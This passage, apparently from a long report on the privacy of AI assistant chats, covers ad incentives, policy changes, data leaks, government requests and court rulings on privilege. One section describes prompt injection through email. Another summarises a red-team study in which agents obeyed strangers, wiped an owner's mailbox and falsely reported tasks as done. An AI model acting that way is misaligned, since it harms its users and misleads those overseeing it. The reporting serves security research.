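OpenAI promises in its advertising principles that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers and always appear separately, with a label. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether advertisements influence the answers. If ChatGPT recommended a hotel chain more often after the chain bought advertisements, the cause could be the payment, a new model or better hotels.

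Commissions, like advertising, can give an operator a reason to skew its assistant's recommendations. OpenAI's policy also covers purchases that it helps people make inside ChatGPT. An operator that takes a cut of such sales, as Meta plans to do with Muse, earns more from some recommendations than others. If it took the same percentage of every sale, the operator would have little reason to prefer one hotel over another of the same price, but some reason to prefer a more expensive one, or to suggest a trip at all.

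### New terms

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic trained its models on consumers' chats only if the consumers had opted in, its safety systems had flagged the chats, or users had reported them. Under a new policy announced on 28 August, existing users got a pop-up window with a switch labelled "You can help improve Claude", which they had to turn off to refuse training, as MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) explained. For those who left it on, Anthropic extended chat storage from 30 days to five years.

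Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are fair. Users had to make a selection to keep using Claude after the deadline, which Anthropic moved from 28 September to 8 October, but agreeing took less effort than refusing.

Operators have a commercial reason to keep their promises, because users who feel betrayed can switch to a competitor. This pressure sometimes works. King and colleagues recount that OpenAI let search engines index chats that users had shared by link, then withdrew the feature after a public backlash. But people noticed because the chats appeared in search results. They would be much less likely to notice a change in how an advertising system used their conversations.

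Critics reply that a company's promises and business model can change after it has collected the data. Users who leave stop adding to the record, but that doesn't by itself erase what is already there. ChatGPT had no advertisements when people confided in it in 2024, but by 2026 its operator had an advertising target in the billions.

Neither Meta nor Anthropic applied its new terms to everything it had already stored, so their changes were less drastic than this argument might suggest. Meta excluded conversations from before 16 December, and Anthropic applied its policy only to new or resumed chats. But someone who had confided in Claude under the old terms could bring that conversation under the new ones by resuming it in November. The next change at either company may not exclude old records, since that depends on the company and its legal duties.

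Few users could keep track of policy changes even if they wanted to. ConductAtlas recorded six altered versions of OpenAI's privacy policy between 19 May and 9 June 2026 and classified five as immaterial. On 9 July it recorded a change to Anthropic's policy that only moved one sentence. OpenAI promises only to publish new versions on its website, unless the law requires another kind of notice, so a user who relied on the website would have to find the rare important change among many trivial ones.

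Open Terms Archive found that Facebook and Instagram had removed a statement that they would not share identifying information, such as a username, with third parties unless the user's messages to the AI included it. The removal doesn't show that Meta began sharing usernames, but users can no longer point to that statement if it does.

### New owners

An operator may also come under new ownership after making promises to its users. OpenAI's policy allows it to disclose personal data to other parties while they examine a possible deal, and to transfer the data to a successor in a reorganisation or bankruptcy. Anthropic's policy has a similar clause covering mergers and bankruptcies. Such terms let a buyer take over a working service without asking every customer to sign up again, and most users would probably be annoyed to lose their history because the company had changed hands.

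The risk is that the new owner wants the records for another purpose. If a failing operator had few other assets, its creditors might get more from selling a billion people's conversations than from selling its equipment. OpenAI's policy allows its affiliates to use personal data only in ways consistent with the policy, but the clause on transfers doesn't place the same condition on a successor. Consumer law or the terms of a sale might impose that condition.

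This danger has no close equivalent among butlers. The creditors of a bankrupt butler agency could sell its client list, but not what each butler had overheard. Users who want to keep an old conversation from a future owner need to delete it before any sale, and OpenAI's 30-day deletion period means they have to plan ahead.

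## Leaks, break-ins and assistants tricked by outsiders

An operator can keep every promise in its policy and still lose its users' secrets to a software fault or a thief. Outsiders can also trick the assistant into revealing them. In the incidents described here, the companies behind the leading assistants exposed only part of the user data they held. The company that came closest to losing all its user data was a smaller one, whose app passes questions on to the leading companies' models.

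### A bug in ChatGPT and an open database at DeepSeek

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users found the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the problem to redis-py, free software that ChatGPT's servers used to fetch users' information from a temporary store. The servers shared a pool of connections to this store. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it, even if it was for a different user.

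Usually the leftover reply only caused an error. But sometimes it contained the kind of information the next request was for, and one user saw another's data. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, OpenAI had made a change that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests. The company took ChatGPT offline about nine hours later.

During those hours, the bug may have shown strangers the first message of a new conversation. It may also have revealed names, email addresses, payment addresses and partial card details for 1.2 per cent of the paying subscribers who were active. OpenAI believes that very few people's payment details reached anyone, because a stranger had to open a misdirected email or a particular billing page to see them.

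A chat's title alone can reveal a lot. If the woman who has started drinking again had written to ChatGPT that morning, someone else might have seen the title "Telling my husband about drinking" in their own list of chats. They probably wouldn't have known who she was, and nobody could have used the bug to look her up. A single change to the servers put every active user at some risk, but the harm was limited and fell on people at random.

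DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made a simpler mistake by leaving one of its databases open to anyone on the internet, with no password. Researchers at the security company Wiz found it in January 2025 after a few minutes of looking. The database held more than a million lines of logs, dating from 6 January, which included users' chats in plain text and secret keys to DeepSeek's own systems. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz reported it.

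Wiz's researchers thought it would be unethical to do much more than list the database's contents, so they didn't count the people in it. A million log lines could come from a few thousand users or several hundred thousand, because one conversation can produce many lines. It is also unclear whether anyone else found the database first, which would have taken no more skill than Wiz needed.

### Shared chats in search results

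When a user shares a chat, the operator puts a copy on a web page and gives the user a link to it. In 2025 many of these pages turned up in search results. A researcher collected nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations this way, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. They included confidential contracts, relationship problems and many requests for LinkedIn posts. That August, Nolan (2025) reported in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats, some with medical and psychological questions.

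ChatGPT had an option that let users make a shared chat "discoverable", and some people seem to have chosen it without understanding it. OpenAI withdrew the option after a public backlash. The company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, acknowledged that it gave users "too many opportunities" to share things by accident (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*).

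These leaks affected a small share of the services' users. Even if the 100,000 ChatGPT conversations all came from different people, the leak affected only about one in 7,000 of its weekly users at the time. All of them had also pressed a button to share the chat. But someone who shares a chat with a friend expects only that friend to read it. In the terms of contextual integrity, the receiver changed from a friend to anyone with a search engine.

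The same thing happened to Claude in July 2026, and not for the first time. Reddit users found a search phrase that brought up a long list of shared chats, according to *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026). Some reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic replied that it doesn't give search engines a directory of shared chats, that nobody can guess the links, and that sharing a chat makes it public. The results, noticed over a weekend, were gone from Google by Monday, but many of the pages still opened for anyone who had kept the link.

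Anthropic's reply accurately describes how the web works, but it is less convincing as a defence of the design, because OpenAI, xAI (which makes Grok) and Anthropic itself had all had the same problem the year before.

### The large exposures of 2026

Chat & Ask AI is a phone app that lets users choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it claims more than 50 million users. In January 2026, 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reported that a badly configured storage service had left users' messages open to outsiders. An independent researcher known as Harry could read 300 million messages from more than 25 million people, and he copied a sample from 60,000 of them for analysis. The files held each user's complete history with the app, including when they wrote and what they had named the chatbot, and some users had asked for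 help writing a suicide note.

The average is only 12 messages a person, so many users can't have confided much. The totals are also uncertain. The OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, gives 406 million records from more than 18 million users of the same app. A record needn't be a message, which might explain part of the difference. Even on the lower count of people, one wrong setting exposed more than 18 million at once, which makes this the clearest example here of a mass failure.

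According to the same entry, CovertLabs researchers found leaks in 196 of the 198 iPhone apps they listed, most of them AI apps. They may have concentrated on apps that looked insecure, so this rate may not be typical of iPhone apps in general.

In October, researchers at the security news site Cybernews found an open storage area belonging to 302.ai, an AI platform. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that it held 17.6 million files, of which more than 144,000 (less than 1 per cent) were chat logs containing personal information. Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026) reports that the other files included business documents. Cybernews did not confirm that anyone malicious had got in.

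Criminals stole Notion users' chats from Fireworks AI, one of Notion's suppliers. Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, had sent Fireworks the transcripts so that a feature called Insights could show customers how they were using AI. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that attackers broke into Fireworks twice that month. The second time, they got in through a company that hosted Fireworks' development machines. So someone who typed a question into Notion was relying on the security of at least two companies they had probably never heard of.

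Fireworks had promised in its contract not to keep Notion's data, but Notion later told customers that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*). Fireworks linked the attack to a group that resells stolen access to language models, so the attackers may not have been looking for anyone's secrets.

The news also reached users slowly. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told Notion on 2 November that the attackers had taken a small dataset, which turned out to contain only artificial test data. Notion cut its connection the next morning and deleted everything it had stored at Fireworks the day after, though this could not remove any copies already stolen. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the attackers might have customer data too. Notion contacted the affected customers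 on 9 November, 16 days after the second break-in.

The theft affected fewer than 1 per cent of Notion's workspaces, though a workspace can belong to one person or to a large company. Most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them, but the text itself may be enough to identify someone, as Lermen and colleagues found with pseudonymous profiles.

| Incident | Extent | Who saw the data |
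|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT bug, March 2023 | Chat titles, and billing details of up to 1.2% of active subscribers | Other users, at random |
| DeepSeek database, January 2025 | More than 1 million log lines | At least the researchers at Wiz |
| Shared chats, 2025 | Nearly 100,000 from ChatGPT and more than 370,000 from Grok | Potentially anyone with a search engine |
| Chat & Ask AI, January 2026 | 18 to 25 million people | At least the researcher who found it |
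| 302.ai, October 2026 | More than 144,000 chat logs | At least the researchers at Cybernews |
| Notion chats at Fireworks, October 2026 | Fewer than 1% of workspaces | Criminals |

The biggest exposure of chats was at Chat & Ask AI, whose maker builds on other companies' models. This fits the argument that large operators can afford better security. So does Amazon's finding that an attacker who used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in early 2026 gave up on well-defended targets and moved to easier ones (Krebs on Security, 2026). But this is little reassurance about the leading assistants, because a single successful attack on one of them could affect forty times as many people as the Chat & Ask AI exposure did.

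### Thefts that the companies didn't notice

A list of incidents leaves out any that nobody discovered. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an attempt to find some of these. Moore's employer, the security company Dragos, sent about two million prompts to companies that run AI models for other businesses. Each prompt contained bait, such as a unique web link or a password-like key. Each piece of bait went to only one place, so anyone who used it must have read that prompt.

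Thieves had been taking data from inside three of these companies, in one case since mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. During a few short periods in late October, a thief copied every request that Dragos sent to one company. The company had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, which suggests that the thief was copying traffic as it arrived. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the thief almost certainly copied real customers' requests along with Dragos's bait.

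Some of the stolen prompts carried a setting called Zero Data Retention, which is supposed to mean that the company never stores them. This setting can't stop a thief who copies a prompt on its way in, and not everyone respected it. An unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the links in more than half of the baited prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no retention or no data collection. In one case, 24 days after Dragos sent a prompt, someone posted its link in a workplace chat. Within two minutes, three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link.

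OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many such companies, dropped three of those companies and removed the no-retention label from 125 of its routes. It found no break-in to its own systems.

Dragos's method probably misses many thefts, because it detects only thieves who use the bait. It can catch someone who tries a stolen password, but not someone who reads that a woman has started drinking again, since that gives them nothing to log in to. She would be the one to discover the theft, if they tried to blackmail her.

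The study doesn't measure how often companies overlook a break-in. If companies normally noticed 60 per cent of break-ins, they would still miss three in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The three cases also aren't fully independent, because one attacker seems to have been behind two of them. And the study concerned companies that mostly serve developers, whereas an ordinary message to ChatGPT goes straight to OpenAI. Still, it is good evidence that users' records aren't necessarily safe just because a company hasn't reported a break-in.

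### How an email can take over an assistant

A thief may be able to steal data without breaking into a server by using prompt injection to make the assistant fetch it. This can work because the model receives a stranger's email in the same document as the operator's instructions and can confuse the two. Operators train their models to resist these attacks and add filters, but these defences only make mistakes less likely.

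In June 2025, Simon Willison, a software developer who helped create the web framework Django, said that an assistant is vulnerable to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. He called this combination the "lethal trifecta" and warned that an attacker can "easily trick" an assistant that has all three, as quoted by Krebs on Security.

Connecting a mailbox can supply all three at once. The inbox holds private messages, anyone can add to it by sending an email, and the assistant may be able to reply. Removing the assistant's permission to send email helps but may not be enough. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025), a security company's research on flaws in ChatGPT that could leak private data, points out that links in an assistant's answers can also carry information to an outsider.

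Removing any one of the three would stop this kind of theft but make the assistant much less useful. When Casey Newton's dot filled in an insurance broker's form, it needed both his private lease and the form itself, which somebody else had written. To finish the job without him, it would also have needed to send the form back. Asking him to approve each message first would help only until he began approving them by reflex.

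### Twenty researchers and six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied what happens when strangers can talk to somebody's agent. In February 2026 they set up six agents using OpenClaw, free software that people can run on their own machines. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and lasting memory, and could use email and the chat service Discord. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to break them.

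They found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. Unsafe behavior also spread from one agent to another. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't, which is especially bad if the task was to delete something private.

In one case, a researcher called Natalie asked Ash, an agent that belonged to her colleague Chris, to keep a made-up password confidential. Ash revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was, and Natalie then asked it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but she kept pressing, and it proposed resetting its whole email account. After she had approved this twice, Ash went ahead without properly checking that the password had gone. Chris's agent lost access to its mail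 to protect Natalie's secret, but the email containing the password still existed.

Ash let a stranger decide what to do with its owner's property. This wasn't simple indiscretion, because Ash did try to keep the confidence. Human servants seldom need to be told that a guest can't give them such orders, but an agent has to work out who is entitled to what from a stream of messages.

Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of agents failing and did not try to estimate how often they fail. One example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. The researchers also made failure more likely than it would be in a careful product by giving the agents unrestricted control of their machines and letting outsiders message the agents directly, against OpenClaw's own security advice. They invited 20 experts to attack the agents, which users of a commercial agent such as Muse don't usually do. Muse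 also has a separate system to block risky actions.

Incident reports can't easily show how often these attacks happen. If an assistant forwards private emails because of a planted instruction, the messages leave from the user's own account and look like normal traffic. The victim may never report a theft because they have no reason to suspect one.

### One trick against a million assistants

Security testers often report the share of attacks that succeed, but that figure doesn't show how many people one attack could harm. Suppose planted text tricks an assistant in 1 per cent of tests. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of working, an attacker who emails a million users will succeed against about 10,000 of them. But if one text in a hundred works every time and the rest never do, an attacker who finds the working text can use it against all million users.

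The attacker can look for that text in private by opening an account and practising on the same model that everyone else uses, whereas a burglar would have no copy of a human butler like Alfred to practise on.

In practice users have different settings, which limits the damage. If 300,000 of the million have connected an inbox, and a third of those let the assistant send email without asking, even the text that always works would expose only 100,000 people's secrets. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts against the same person have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

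A single successful injection against a software company can affect many of its users through an update. In January 2026, an attacker planted an instruction in a bug report for Cline, an AI tool for programmers that used a model to sort such reports. By exploiting several further weaknesses, the attacker then got unwanted software, OpenClaw, into an official update. Thousands of systems installed it without their owners' consent, according to the security firm grith.ai, cited by Krebs on Security.

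Research on secret loyalties considers a more extreme case, in which someone covertly trains a model to serve an undisclosed party. Every copy of the assistant would then work for that party from the start.

The same uniformity also helps defenders. An operator that notices thousands of accounts receiving the same strange text can block it for everyone. People who run their own agents have to find and fix each fault themselves, and some don't. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security, quickly found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. Anyone who got into one could read months of its owner's private messages and change what the owner saw. The owners had kept their records away from the big operators, and a thief would still have had to steal from them one at a time.

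## Court orders, warrants and government access

A court can order an operator to hand over its users' chats, and the operator must obey once it has run out of appeals. Chats can reach the authorities or a courtroom in four ways. Police may demand a known person's records, or ask the operator to identify who typed a particular prompt. A judge in a civil lawsuit may order the operator to keep or produce millions of people's conversations. An operator may also report a user to the police on its own initiative.

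All of these can let a person's confidences be used against them without their permission, so they are betrayals in the sense used here. Some are still justified. For example, few people would want a butler to stay silent if his employer were abusing children.

### Records of one known user

*Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) reports that the FBI has obtained a suspect's prompts to Grok by serving a warrant on xAI. The FBI already knew whose account it wanted. Police have served similar warrants on email providers for decades.

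To get a warrant, American police must persuade a judge that they have probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. A subpoena is much easier to get, and usually no judge reviews it beforehand. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives police the content of chats. xAI's policy is vaguer and lists a subpoena among the possibilities. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) lets the company disclose data without a warrant or subpoena in an emergency, if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

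Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, argues that American law requires a warrant regardless of an operator's policy. The Stored Communications Act protects the contents of electronic communications, and courts have accepted for more than 20 years that a person communicates electronically with a website even though only a computer answers. On this view, prompts and replies are contents too. The government seems to agree, since an agent cited the Act when seeking a warrant for ChatGPT records. Pfefferkorn allows that the agent may just have copied his usual template.

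A federal judge in California, however, found on 3 December 2026 that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She was deciding whether to keep court papers secret in lawsuits over a mass shooting in Canada, so her ruling doesn't settle what police need. But if other courts go further and hold that the Act doesn't cover chatbots, users will depend on the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and on policies that operators can change.

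In civil cases, the Act also generally stops companies from giving private litigants the contents of other people's messages. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil subpoenas but promises to produce only what the law permits, and to notify users first where it legally can. But a litigant may not need OpenAI's help. If the woman who has started drinking again gets divorced, her husband's lawyer can ask the court to make her produce the chats herself, as he could with her emails.

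### Finding a user from a prompt

In 2025 an undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations was chatting with the administrator of several child abuse sites on the dark web. The agent didn't know who the administrator was, but the administrator had mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and its replies. The government used these exchanges to get a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the account. Brewster (2025) reported the case for Forbes in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*, after a court in Maine unsealed the papers.

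The prompts apparently had nothing to do with the crimes, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*, but the government used them to try to identify the user. The warrant also sought the user's other conversations, name, address and payment details. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet, whose contents aren't public, and the government arrested a suspect.

The case for government access was very strong here. The crime was grave, investigators had struggled to identify the man by other means, and a judge approved the search. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, thought the search was properly limited because it covered only an account that had entered one specific prompt and received two long, specific replies, which an innocent person's account was very unlikely to match.

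Other searches of this kind would catch many more people. Suppose somebody in a small town has poisoned a dog with antifreeze, and police request a list of everyone who has asked ChatGPT how antifreeze affects dogs. If one in 100,000 of its 1.2 billion weekly users has done so, the list would include 12,000 people, most of them worried dog owners. Police could narrow it by place and date, but they would still be starting with a large group of people and looking for a suspect among them.

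Google's experience suggests that demand can grow quickly. Once Google began complying with geofence warrants, which cover everyone who was in a certain area at a certain time, they grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them. The Supreme Court took up such warrants in Chatrie. Before the decision, Pfefferkorn predicted that people would keep arguing about how it applied to AI, whatever the outcome.

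OpenAI's policy at the time of the Homeland Security warrant required requests to "unambiguously identify" the accounts concerned, which seems to rule out the antifreeze search. But an operator can't always follow its own policy when a judge orders otherwise.

### How often governments ask

The table combines figures from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025 with the latest figures from its *Trust & transparency* page. Account details include names, email addresses and payment information. Content means the chats and files themselves.

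| Period | Requests for account details | Requests for content | Emergency requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

These numbers are tiny for such a large service. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received about one request for content per 8 million current weekly ChatGPT users. In the second half of 2025, when ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts, or about one in 9.5 million.

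Requests are also growing much faster than the number of users. The total rose elevenfold in 18 months. Requests for content nearly doubled in the last six of those months. If they kept growing at that rate, they would reach about 2,300 in the first half of 2028, which is still only one for every half a million of today's users.

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content and one of the ten emergency requests. Its report doesn't give reasons for the others, so some may have failed because OpenAI had no matching data.

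Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* for the same six months shows even smaller numbers. Anthropic received two requests for content, covering eight accounts, and complied with both. It received 20 requests for account details and provided data for seven. Agencies also asked it seven times to preserve data while they sought a proper order. Anthropic tells users about requests unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency.

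National security demands are harder to count because the US government lets companies publish them only in ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 such demands in the second half of 2025, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for all of 2024. If OpenAI's actual number was at the top of its range, it received more national security demands than requests for chat content from ordinary police.

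### The New York Times orders

The largest known demand for ChatGPT records came from newspapers. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted to show that ChatGPT reproduced their work, and much of the evidence was in the conversations of people with no part in the lawsuits.

At a hearing in January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve all its chat logs. She asked instead whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI replied that users had asked for deletion and that privacy laws around the world gave them this right. By May it still hadn't told her whether it would keep such chats without an order, so she ordered it to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy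 law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

The two-page order required OpenAI to keep chats that users deleted, even users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. If the woman who has started drinking again had deleted her chat in June 2025, OpenAI would have had to set a copy aside for the court. Sidney Stein, the district judge who supervised the case, left the order in place that month. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). No doubt some would, but the order also covered everyone who deleted a chat out of embarrassment or tidiness. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended in September 2025.

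OpenAI can preserve chats without anyone outside the company reading them, but the publishers also wanted to examine some. They first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion chats, later asked for 120 million, and settled for 20 million, which they picked from a list OpenAI supplied. OpenAI expected to search this sample and hand over the relevant chats. In October 2025 the publishers asked for the whole sample, and in November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce it after removing identifying details.

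In a December brief, OpenAI (2025) argued that the users had no role in the case and no chance to object. The publishers and their expert had themselves estimated that 0.001 to 0.006 per cent of conversations had some specific relevance to their claims. In a sample of 20 million, that is 200 to 1,200 conversations. OpenAI offered to find these with search terms and to analyse the rest without showing anyone the text.

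OpenAI also pointed out that its software would remove names, contact details and identifying numbers but would leave in what people had written about their finances or immigration status. It complained that Wang had protected the Times's own ChatGPT logs from disclosure. OpenAI had a legal interest in keeping the evidence from its opponents, but it was right that removing names may not protect users, as Lermen and colleagues' work on pseudonymous profiles showed.

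Wang thought even the unrelated conversations were relevant, because they showed what else people do with ChatGPT, which bore on OpenAI's defence. Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. He relied on three safeguards: the reduction from billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting who may see the material. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, a law firm's summary, also notes his view that users have a weaker privacy interest in chats they "voluntarily disclosed to OpenAI" than people have in secretly recorded phone calls.

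These safeguards matter because lawyers and experts who leak material under a protective order risk punishment by the court, whereas a thief can post it online. The comparison with phone calls is less convincing, because people who use ChatGPT choose to send their words to OpenAI but not to the Times.

A heavy user had a fair chance of being in the sample. Suppose OpenAI held 20 billion conversations and the publishers had picked 20 million at random. Each conversation would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being picked, and someone with 500 conversations would have a 39 per cent chance of having at least one in the sample.

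In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In July the Times and the other publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They accused it of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, continuing to delete logs after Wang's order, and redacting the 20 million so heavily that they were unusable. They also alleged that OpenAI had searched its logs for their articles while telling the court that it couldn't. The motion gives only one side's account, but if the last allegation is true, OpenAI may find it harder to tell police that it can't search for everyone who typed a certain phrase.

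The users' interests sometimes ran against both sides. Deletion and heavy redaction protected them, and the publishers treated both as misconduct.

### When the operator reports a user

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, about 160 for every government request it received. The center, an American clearing house, reviews the reports and sends them to police. A report may include the illegal material and information about the user and the child. The number of users reported is smaller because OpenAI may file several reports about one person, according to its *Report on Child Safety Reporting*.

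American law requires companies to report child abuse material they find but doesn't require them to look for it. OpenAI chooses to search, so it must report what it finds. No judge reviews a report before it leaves the company, so users have less protection than they do when the government needs a warrant. Most people would accept that to catch child abusers.

Threats of violence are harder to judge. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company didn't tell the police, and she opened another account. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself. Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police.

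Survivors, victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI. The Canadian Press reports that the judge ordered the release of most of Van Rootselaar's chats on 8 December 2026, against OpenAI's wishes, with the parts about weapons and explosives withheld. The suits also concern ChatGPT's replies, including those to requests for violent sexual fantasies from a user who had said she was a minor.

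With hindsight, OpenAI should clearly have reported her, but it has to set a rule for everyone in advance. Suppose 100 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are planning a killing. A system that flags all of them, and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 other users, would flag about 12,100 people. Fewer than 1 per cent of them would be dangerous, and the others may include crime novelists and people angry with their bosses. Staff could rule out most of the others by reading their chats, but that is itself a loss of privacy.

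OpenAI's reviewers have only a stranger's words and perhaps an email address, whereas a butler who found a gun and a list of names would have known his employer for years.

The lawsuits may push operators to report more, because the families of people killed can sue over a failure to warn, whereas a novelist visited by the police may never find out why they came. OpenAI's transparency page has no figure for referrals over planned violence, so outsiders can't use it to tell whether the company has lowered its threshold for reporting since the shooting.

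### What a butler, a doctor and a lawyer can be made to reveal

A duty of confidentiality forbids someone from volunteering a secret. Privilege lets them, or the person who confided in them, refuse a court's demand for it. Many people who owe a duty of confidentiality can't offer privilege. The table shows the general position in the United States, though the details vary by state.

| Confidant | Duty to keep secrets | Whether a court can compel disclosure |
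|---|---|---|
| Butler | Whatever his contract contains | Yes |
| Doctor | Professional and legal duty | Generally yes in federal courts, while many states have a privilege with exceptions |
| Psychotherapist | Professional and legal duty | Generally no, since a Supreme Court ruling in 1996 |
| Lawyer | Professional and legal duty | Generally no, unless the client wanted help with a crime or fraud |
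| AI assistant | The operator's policy and general law | Yes, from the operator or the user |

English judges can order a butler or a doctor to answer questions in court, but usually not a lawyer. An AI assistant starts out in the same position as the butler, but it is much more useful to the opposing side because it has a dated transcript, while a butler may honestly not remember what was said.

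### United States v. Heppner

In 2025 prosecutors were investigating Bradley Heppner, a company executive, on suspicion of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. He was later charged and pleaded not guilty. During the investigation he used Claude, without his lawyers suggesting it, to prepare reports on how he might defend himself. FBI agents searched his home that November and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Anthropic didn't hand over anything. Heppner's lawyers argued that the documents were privileged because he had included what his lawyers told him and had later shared the contents with them.

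In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect the defendant's communications with Claude. He thought he was the first judge in the country to decide the question. The privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Claude isn't a lawyer, and Rakoff held that this alone defeated the claim.

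He gave two further reasons. First, the chats weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy said that it collected them, used such data for training and could disclose it to third parties, including government regulators. The second reason, which Rakoff considered a closer call, was Heppner's purpose. His lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them, but they hadn't told him to use it. The question for Rakoff was therefore whether Heppner had wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude says it doesn't give any. Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent.

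The ruling's reasoning about confidentiality is the most worrying for ordinary users, because it could apply to almost any assistant, but it is also the easiest to challenge. Email providers can disclose messages to the authorities too, yet clients don't lose privilege by emailing their lawyers. Anthropic's use of chats for training was also narrower than readers of the ruling might assume, because the policy that Rakoff cited generally required users to opt in.

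Rakoff also rejected a claim under the work product doctrine, which protects material that lawyers or their agents prepare for a case. Heppner had acted on his own, and the reports didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy when he wrote them.

A week earlier, in a civil case, Warner, a federal court in Michigan had reached a different result for someone who had used ChatGPT and had no lawyer. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) contrasts the two rulings and lists questions Rakoff left open, including whether a lawyer's own use of AI is protected and whether a private AI tool would make a difference. The decisions can coexist because someone who represents themselves has to do a lawyer's preparation, whereas Heppner had lawyers and acted without them.

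Commentators disagree about the Heppner ruling. *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, from the Northern District of New York Federal Court Bar Association, defends it. The article treats a chatbot as more like a party to a conversation than a tool such as a word processor, so telling it a secret means telling someone else. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, think the ruling is wrong and threatens the help AI could give people with legal problems. As they read it, even a defendant who needs an AI translator to talk to their lawyer could lose privilege.

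### Whether AI chats should be privileged

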